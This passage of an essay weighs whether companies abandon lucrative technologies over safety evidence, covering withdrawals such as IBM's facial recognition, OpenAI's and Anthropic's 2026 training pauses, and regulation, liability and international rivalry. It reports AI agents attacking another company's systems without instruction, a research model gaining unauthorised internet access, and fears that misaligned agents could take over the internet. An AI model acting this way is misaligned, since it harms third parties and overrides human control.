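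Le Menestrel and Rode found that in virtually all the cases they reviewed, companies expected to profit by carrying on. But most of those cases came from a collection of ignored warnings, so the review can't show whether expecting a profit set these companies apart from firms that stopped. Merck, which withdrew Vioxx, had also expected to profit from it.

Cases of successful restraint may be missing from the record. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in a Verfassungsblog essay that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but largely forget proposals that nobody built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Maas points out that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they pursued or considered. In England, inventors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries, partly because many people wrongly believed that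 Parliament had banned them.

Most of his examples involve states and weapons, not firms. Firms leave little trace when they quietly drop a dangerous product before launch or quietly keep selling one, so the missing records could hide either behaviour. No historian has studied most of the risks that chemical companies reported under the EPA's 1991 amnesty.

AI Impacts also says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases of restraint is that it is often unclear who could have collected the value given up. For example, trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by a month or more and saved many thousands of lives. But Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra from an earlier start, since demand for vaccines was not changing quickly.

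### How often alarms prove false

A firm that stops may also be giving up a safe product, as Merrell did. The best-known attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's series *Late lessons from early warnings*. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that someone had called needless regulation, and found 88, many of them from a few books by critics of regulation.

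Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not real. They relied on international scientific reviews where these existed, then national reviews, then journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Not yet settled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
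| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, an expected return of a maize disease in 1971, and swine flu in 1976. Officials feared that the flu would return as an epidemic and vaccinated 40 million Americans, but the epidemic never came. Some people died because of the programme. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restricting a product or technology, and saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label.

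Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that their criteria can label a risk "real" when nobody has shown any harm. For instance, Hansen and Tickner sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complains in an article on Cambridge Network that their definition of a false alarm excludes any scare that did not lead to regulation. It also says, wrongly, that they considered the MMR question open. They reported that large studies had found no link with autism.

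The definition is reasonable for judging regulators but not firms. It counts the Bendectin alarm as unregulated, although the company lost a product because of it. The Dalkon Shield contraceptive is also in this category.

The result also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Four out of 88 is about 5%, but the share would be 41% if all 32 unsettled risks turned out to be imaginary and regulators had acted on each. Allan Mazur, a professor at Syracuse University, got a similar figure by a different method. He judged 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, whether or not a government had acted on them, and found 13 (42%) mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

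Mazur also found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of press coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was right. By that standard, the warning cigarette makers received in 1950 was one of the more reliable ones.

A firm can sometimes respond to a doubtful warning without giving up the product. In 1986 Manville, by then bankrupt over asbestos, learned that its fibreglass might be linked to cancer. It labelled the product as a possible carcinogen, despite its lawyers' reluctance. It took almost five years to establish that the excess of cancers among fibreglass workers was too small to justify the label. Le Menestrel and Rode report that the company benefited from the decision anyway.

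## What AI companies have paused, delayed or withdrawn

AI companies have mostly responded to safety evidence by keeping the product and changing the terms on which they supply it, as Manville did with fibreglass in 1986. A few have given up a product or stopped serving a group of customers. In 2026 the two leading developers also halted or postponed training new models for days or weeks.

### Facial recognition in 2020

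IBM told members of Congress on 8 June 2020 that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that the company opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Two weeks earlier a Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd, and protests against the police had spread across the country.

The evidence against the software was two years old by then. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested how well three companies' programs could tell men from women in photographs. IBM's program misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. IBM first responded by improving the program, so the findings alone did not make it leave. The protests probably determined when it left. The business was also easy to give up because it earned little, as CNBC reported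 at the time.

IBM did not leave the field entirely. In 2023 it won a £54.7 million British government contract for a system that helps police and immigration officers match faces. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system could not process video and was not for mass surveillance.

Two days after IBM's letter, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its face-matching service, Rekognition, to give Congress time to write rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely. In early 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting one that used Rekognition. Amazon denied relaxing the pause, noting that Rekognition does more than compare faces. Police forces that wanted face matching could still buy it from rivals such as Clearview AI.

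### Chatbots for minors

In 2025 Character.AI withdrew its main product, open-ended chat with invented characters, from children. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. Other families sued later. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November.

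The lawsuits alone do not explain the timing of the announcement, because they had been running for a year. In September the Federal Trade Commission had asked Character.AI and six other companies how their chatbots affected children, and the day before the announcement two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. Stopping was also fairly cheap, since by the company's account fewer than 10% of its users were under 18, and it offered them interactive stories instead. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits.

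### Two studies of abandoned systems

Researchers have also looked for patterns across abandoned AI systems, mostly ones built for a single purpose such as screening job applicants. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) examined 40 campaigns against systems that critics considered harmful. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, some by choice and some because the law required it. Typically, people noticed a problem, gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the system's owner, who then decided whether to abandon it. Campaigners often had to repeat some of these steps.

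Some systems were withdrawn much faster than others. Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay in 2016 and dropped it the same year after it began posting offensive messages. The *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* classes this withdrawal as the owner's choice. In Arkansas, a computer program that allocated home care to disabled people cut many people's hours, and no state official could explain why. The state resisted calls to drop the program and gave it up only three years later, after a court ruled against it.

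Johnson and colleagues chose 40 cases that were varied and well documented, so the 24 successes among them should not be read as a success rate. They also relied on public sources, and suspect that owners had further, undisclosed reasons, such as pressure from shareholders.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, started from a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 (about 4%) in which someone had abandoned a system. Ethical concerns, most often about bias or privacy, contributed to 81 of these. Complaints from users, experts or the press played a part in about half, and legal concerns in about 40%.

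Organisations had put 85% of the 91 systems into use before dropping them. That figure is a poor guide to when companies usually abandon AI, because systems unknown to outsiders rarely cause public controversy. To find less visible cases, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who build or manage AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned systems and five that the respondent thought the organisation should have abandoned. Technical problems in development contributed to 14 of these 17 cases, and a shortage of money, staff or computing power contributed to nine. Only three involved ethical concerns and one a legal concern. Many of the abandoned projects had ended before anyone used them.

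The survey is small and its respondents volunteered, but its results suggest that developers drop AI projects mainly because the projects don't work or cost too much. Developers may also find it easier to admit to concerns about cost than about safety. Stanford University researchers took down a language model called Alpaca after critics warned that it could spread misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh note that the university's public statement mentioned only the expense of running it.

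Some apparent abandonments are also temporary or partial. Chappidi and Singh had to exclude many because the owner had only moved or altered the system. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later ran them in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept selling the rest.

### Holding back a model

A frontier developer can also finish a model but limit who gets it. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over nine months because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation. Little money was at stake, since OpenAI had no commercial product at the time.

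Anthropic had much more to sell in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore delayed wider sales by about two months, and it probably gave defenders a useful head start over attackers.

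### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. It explained the first halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July, a group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to. Early tests also suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

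OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, which follows pretraining, a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. It wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

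The pause on Astra was short. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did reach the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards for release. It was on sale by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. The evidence that Astra was dangerous had grown stronger between the pause and the launch, and OpenAI relied on better safeguards to manage that danger. The biologists at Asilomar had similarly matched containment to risk, but OpenAI did so while customers were waiting to buy the product.

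The second halt began after a research model gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI first stopped only the training run involved. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The company announced the wider pause on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, so the full halt may have lasted as little as six days. ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers kept running throughout, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned to start a new one.

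OpenAI had a reasonably clear condition for ending this pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then retest its defences. But OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the condition, and it had a great deal to gain from restarting. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review earlier in the year in which two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

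OpenAI expects to pause training again as new problems arise, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI later said the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). The claim is plausible because its rivals could keep training in the meantime, but a pause of about a week cannot have shortened a lead measured in months by much.

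### Amodei's case for pacing

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI announced its first halt, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and said a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic changed course within weeks. 北京商报 reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training after incidents in tests of its own models.

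In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

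Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei used "pacing" to mean leaving enough time to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm it, rather than halting training. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

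Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined possible legislation and gave three reasons for rejecting a full stop: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believed companies could build AI safely. He also announced a delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary. Anthropic also paused launches of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

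### What six weeks buys

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", given how little separates the leading American developers. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is at most half a day for each week without pretraining, because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

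Both could be right. A six-week delay may hurt a company in a close race even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The forecast also leaves out the purpose Amodei gave for the delay. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile without postponing any capability.

Anthropic's less conspicuous measure might achieve more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued this as AI automated more research, the waits would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. He would prefer an immediate pause in AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small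 would take many years.

### Whose interest a slowdown serves

A general slowdown could also help the leading companies stay ahead, and rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would keep newcomers out, much as limits on CFCs favoured DuPont. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning trying to shape rules to its own advantage. Those critics can cite his first essay, where he writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, likewise argued for common standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind.

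OpenAI may have had a further motive in September. It was short of computing power, and a company that cannot serve all its customers gives up less by training more slowly, because it can use the spare chips to serve them. But Altman expected slowing down to have drawbacks, and thought them worth accepting to keep people confident in American AI companies (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)).

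Amodei replies to the accusation that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In the best-known example, Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety work. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice.

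Amodei's proposals are better evidence of his motives than his account of the past. He opposes federal rules that would override stricter state laws or shield AI companies from lawsuits, though a company seeking protection would want both. Anthropic also delayed its own training before any rule required its rivals to do so. It could still be acting out of self-interest, since Amodei himself says a reputation for caution helps it recruit. But the accusation of self-interest doesn't settle whether a slowdown is necessary, because a necessary slowdown could also benefit the leading companies.

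### Whether any developer has given up a lucrative line

| Step | Kind of stopping | Trigger | Cost | Duration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, general facial recognition, 2020 | Abandonment | Protests; evidence of bias | Little revenue | Lasting | Contract for police face matching, 2023 |
| Amazon, police use of Rekognition, 2020 | Pause | Protests; evidence of bias | One group of customers | One year, then indefinite | Sales to others continued |
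| Character.AI, open-ended chat for minors, 2025 | Withdrawal from one group | Lawsuits; threatened ban | Under 10% of users | Lasting so far | Interactive stories |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted release | Hacking ability | Some wider sales | About two months | Similar model on general sale |
| OpenAI, first halt, summer 2026 | Pause | Attack by its agents; Astra's hacking ability | Large, by its own account | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Astra on sale by 11 September |
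| OpenAI, second halt, September 2026 | Pause | Unauthorised internet access | Some competitive cost | 6 to 11 days | Training resumed without internet access |
| Anthropic, next pretraining run, November 2026 | Pause | No incident; security and alignment work | Part of its lead | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

No frontier developer is known to have abandoned a lucrative line of work over safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted or postponed models, but they kept selling the ones they already had. IBM abandoned a product that earned little. Character.AI kept more than 90% of its users.

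A developer could have dropped a promising but dangerous project without announcing it. Chappidi and Singh's survey suggests that most abandoned projects attract no publicity, though few of those ended over safety. Their incident data stop in October 2025, before any of the 2026 halts. Developers have also had little time to respond to warnings. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only in July, and DuPont took more than 13 years after the first warning to give up CFCs.

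The companies' published policies make it hard to predict what would lead them to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. On major steps such as pausing development, most policies used phrases like "may consider", and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Some companies have since revised their policies.

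Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed in safe AI is firmer, but it leaves the company to judge the evidence, as DuPont's 1975 promise and Philip Morris's 1954 promise did. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured their risks against those of competitors. If each company accepts as much risk as its rivals do, they could all lower their standards together without breaking their own policies.

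## Which causes carry over to frontier AI

No frontier developer has given up a lucrative line of work over safety, but companies in other industries have, and some people hope AI companies will follow them. They argue that certain causes led firms to give up lucrative technologies after safety evidence, and that those causes already exist for frontier AI or people can create them. DuPont's exit from CFCs gives the first claim some support, though CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Most of the disagreement is about the second claim.

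### The argument and the reply

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethics. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, and countries reached that position without explicitly coordinating. Grace also thinks the commercial pull of new technology is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

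Her most distinctive point is that an AI that killed everyone would be worthless to its maker. Tobacco and asbestos companies could profit while other people died. If AI executives believed their next system would probably cause human extinction, they would have no commercial reason to build it. They might still build such a system by mistake, or because they thought the risk was small.

Several writers on AI cite the ozone treaty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) treats the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent for an international body to control advanced AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious and says the treaty worked because scientists agreed on the risk, industry could identify alternatives, and governments compensated those who stood to lose.

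Opponents of the argument accept most of this history but say it includes nothing like AI. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* points out that earlier campaigns never faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology politicians saw as uniquely important to national competitiveness. On this view, AI resembles the railways more than CFCs. A commenter on the forum post *What does it take to ban a thing* asks whether any government has ever held back a technology that "spits out piles of gold" and has no substitute offering 90% of its value.

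It is hard to find a profitable technology that was given up even though it had no substitute. Thalidomide earned Grünenthal almost half its revenue, but people who had trouble sleeping could take other sleeping pills. Nuclear power is a larger example. AI Impacts estimates that restricting it has sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars a year, but coal and gas plants can produce the same electricity.

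Matthijs Maas, who collected many cases of restraint for Verfassungsblog, concedes that past technologies were easier to abandon when they needed years of work before earning anything, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. But AI developers can sell each model while building the next, and several companies are developing frontier models.

### Evidence

DuPont changed its position after scientists measured a loss of ozone over populated countries. Nobody can similarly measure the harm that most worries many AI researchers, losing control of a system more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues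 (2025) contrast AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risk from past accidents and known faults. Testers can check a model for dangers that someone has thought of, but they may miss others.

Some harm has already happened. Families have blamed chatbots for suicides, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, the American campaign group ARI and its allies told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents made clear that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks (ARI 2026). By the standards used to grade evidence about medicines, the incidents amount to a few case reports. They support one step in the predicted mechanism by showing that agents can do serious damage without being told to, but they don't show that a more capable system would try to take over or that it would succeed.

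Many products have been taken off the market on weak evidence, including most of the withdrawn drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues studied. But those drugs had harmed particular patients, and doctors outside the company could report the cases. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models. ARI complains that the companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of such models, and that lawmakers cannot tell whether the companies keep their own safety commitments.

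Outsiders are gaining some access to frontier AI companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. Outside auditors and evaluators may find problems that a company has missed, but unless the law entitles them to look and to publish, they need the company's permission to do either.

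A company that has not decided what evidence would make it stop is unlikely to stop, even when a finding is clear. Stelling and colleagues criticise one safety policy because it commits the company to pausing development "when necessary" but doesn't define when that would be.

People also disagree about whether to wait for better evidence or produce it by building more. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both ways of learning. Developing a technology reveals its dangers, but some steps can't be undone. Waiting slows development but preserves the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. The paper concludes that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. It appeared in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack makes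 that conclusion harder to defend, though a pause in 2023 might only have postponed the attack.

### Substitutes

DuPont could replace its CFCs with chemicals that it expected to sell at five to ten times the price. AI developers have no substitute as attractive. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes giving up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building "tool AI" for narrower purposes instead. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, expects this to involve larger sacrifices than its advocates hope (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*). A narrow system that designs drugs could be very valuable, but much of the commercial appeal of frontier models is that one model can do many kinds of work with little supervision.

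The models already on sale are a more promising substitute. A developer that stops training its next model can keep selling the current one, as OpenAI did during its halts. But suppose the current model earns $30 billion a year. If the developer skips the next model while its rivals build theirs, customers will leave and income might fall to $10 billion, whereas most of the $30 billion is safe if all the developers skip it. DuPont was in a similar position, since it could sell its expensive substitutes only once a rule stopped its rivals from selling CFCs.

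Investors would still lose the growth they had paid for. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so a lasting halt would threaten the whole company's valuation. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and could survive without a frontier model. If the pattern in the older cases holds, they should find it easier to stop. But AI can draw people away from Google's search engine, so Google might see giving up frontier models as a threat to its main business.

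The substitute companies actually offer is a better-checked version of the same model. Checking adds cost and delay, and it is unclear how much more customers will pay for a checked model. Checking may be enough to deal with misuse, but the developer still keeps building more capable systems.

### Regulation

American developers have more reason to expect binding rules than they did a year ago. A June 2026 draft bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By early December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, none of which would override stronger state laws, a shift that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable.

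All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside the companies and is the first of these bills that would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

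None of these bills is law, and Congress has a poor record of passing such legislation. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto what they pass. The president's terms, as Basu (2026) summarizes them in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, are that the companies press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. But the White House was considering giving its accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

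Companies also try to shape the rules, as DuPont did. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to block a dangerous model. In November, Amodei proposed letting the government block both releases and internal training. Anthropic may have been responding to the criticism, or the earlier draft may only have been what it thought Congress would pass.

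Existing laws can make developers disclose more, but they give them little reason to stop. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's stronger AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The European Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or order them to withdraw a model, and it can change the training threshold without a full parliamentary vote. But *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, describes the EU as retreating from safety towards competitiveness, partly because it fears an American backlash.

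In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Such a principle could lead to limits later. The ozone negotiations began similarly, with a 1985 convention that committed governments to cooperate on research and monitoring but not to cut CFCs.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect binding international rules only after a crisis, as happened with nuclear safety after Chernobyl and bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. The ozone treaty is a partial exception. Governments signed it before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic hole or counted any victims, but the hole had already alarmed the public. An AI incident short of a catastrophe could lead to rules in the same way, although the attack on Hugging Face did not lead to a law within five months.

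### Liability

Lawsuits have already changed how AI companies treat children. Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from minors after families sued, though regulators were also pressing it. Parents have also sued OpenAI over the death of a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Such claims are easier to bring than the early asbestos claims because the conversations are recorded and the product can be identified from them. These lawsuits give a company a reason to change a chatbot or limit who can use it, but not to stop training new models.

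The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the victim was not OpenAI's customer. Such liability could influence developers' decisions soon, because a cyberattack does its damage in days, whereas asbestos took decades. It would work less well for models whose weights anyone can download, since a victim may not be able to prove which model an attacker used or who had altered it.

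Liability fails to deter the largest harms because even the richest developer could not pay the damages, and after human extinction there would be no courts to award them. The risk of their own deaths should deter executives more than any lawsuit, but only if they believe the danger is real.

Insurers could charge careless developers more. In 2025, some American insurers instead sought permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. An exclusion leaves the insured company or its customers to bear the risk, and it may make cautious customers buy less. These exclusions are weak evidence that AI is very dangerous, because insurers also avoid risks they can't price. Insurers' early refusals to cover asbestos workers did not stop the asbestos companies.

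### Reputation

Many people are uneasy about AI and use it anyway. A poll for the newsletter Transformer found that American voters want the next president to support a slowdown, yet more than a billion people worldwide use AI. Customers punish a firm mainly to protect themselves, and a person who cancels a chatbot subscription is no safer from a global catastrophe. Customers could switch to a more careful company, as shoppers switched to aerosol cans without CFCs, but that would reward the company for continuing to build frontier models.

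Staff may have more influence than customers. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. Competition for them encourages companies to be somewhat safer than their rivals, but a company that stopped frontier work altogether would probably lose the researchers who had joined to do it.

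Scientists have sometimes made a whole subject taboo. According to AI Impacts, climate scientists largely avoided research on geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A taboo that one respected person can break is fragile. A taboo would also be harder to establish in AI, where thousands of people have already built careers.

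### Rivals

Frontier AI has few developers, just as CFCs had few large producers, so the number of companies doesn't explain why AI is the harder case. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord are best known as developers of AI models or services, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. DuPont had about a quarter of world CFC capacity, so its exit alone still left most of the supply to other companies.

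Competition law is one obstacle to a joint pause in training. American law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit output, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big car makers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The comparison is imperfect because the car makers were accused of holding back a safety improvement, but the case shows that an agreement to delay technology can bring a lawsuit. Companies can still pause separately or ask the government for a rule that binds them all.

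Chinese competitors are a bigger obstacle. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at around seven months. Chinese companies also release many of their best models as open weights. Unlike DuPont, which could close a factory, these companies can't withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it.

Governments also want AI for themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the United States and China both see it as essential to their power, and that China will not accept inspections that expose its companies' confidential weights and training methods. No government thought CFCs would decide the balance of power. Even so, Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union resisted limits on CFCs before accepting them, according to *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries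 that stayed outside it, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join.

Climate policy provides evidence for both sides. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* describes how American politicians turned against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because it did not require China to cut emissions. An AI treaty that bound only the United States or only China would probably fail in the same way. *Notes from the other existential risk* notes that many climate campaigners once thought China was wrecking climate efforts, and that it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. But China can profit from selling solar panels, whereas slowing AI would give it nothing similar to sell.

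Carlsmith argues that fear of a rival does not always make racing the best choice. He supposes that there is a 50% chance of human extinction if one's own country rushes to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To turn these odds into a decision, suppose a surviving world is worth 100 if one's own country leads it, 50 if the rival does and 75 if they share power. Extinction is worth nothing, and if both rush, each is equally likely to win. The expected values for one's own country are then:

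| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Own country holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| Own country rushes | 50 | 35 |

Each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Two governments could hold back without any threat of punishment if they trusted each other, but both would race if each expected the other to race.

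The result depends on what each government believes. With the other numbers unchanged, a government that put the extinction risk from rushing alone below 32.5% would rush even if its rival held back. Carlsmith acknowledges that leaders who think the danger is imaginary have no reason to cooperate. Better evidence could therefore make an agreement between countries easier to keep, as well as persuading one company to stop.

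### How anyone would detect a breach

Scientists discovered illegal CFC-11 production by measuring the air, but only after it had gone on for years. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air, so inspectors would have to look for the chips. The largest training runs need thousands of them, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide register of advanced chips, identity checks on buyers, and hardware that limits computing to a set amount. They admit that some of this technology isn't ready.

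It is also easier to find a data centre than to know what it is used for. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Chips can be hard to track too. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that he had been unaware of chips reaching China through a company called Megaspeed.

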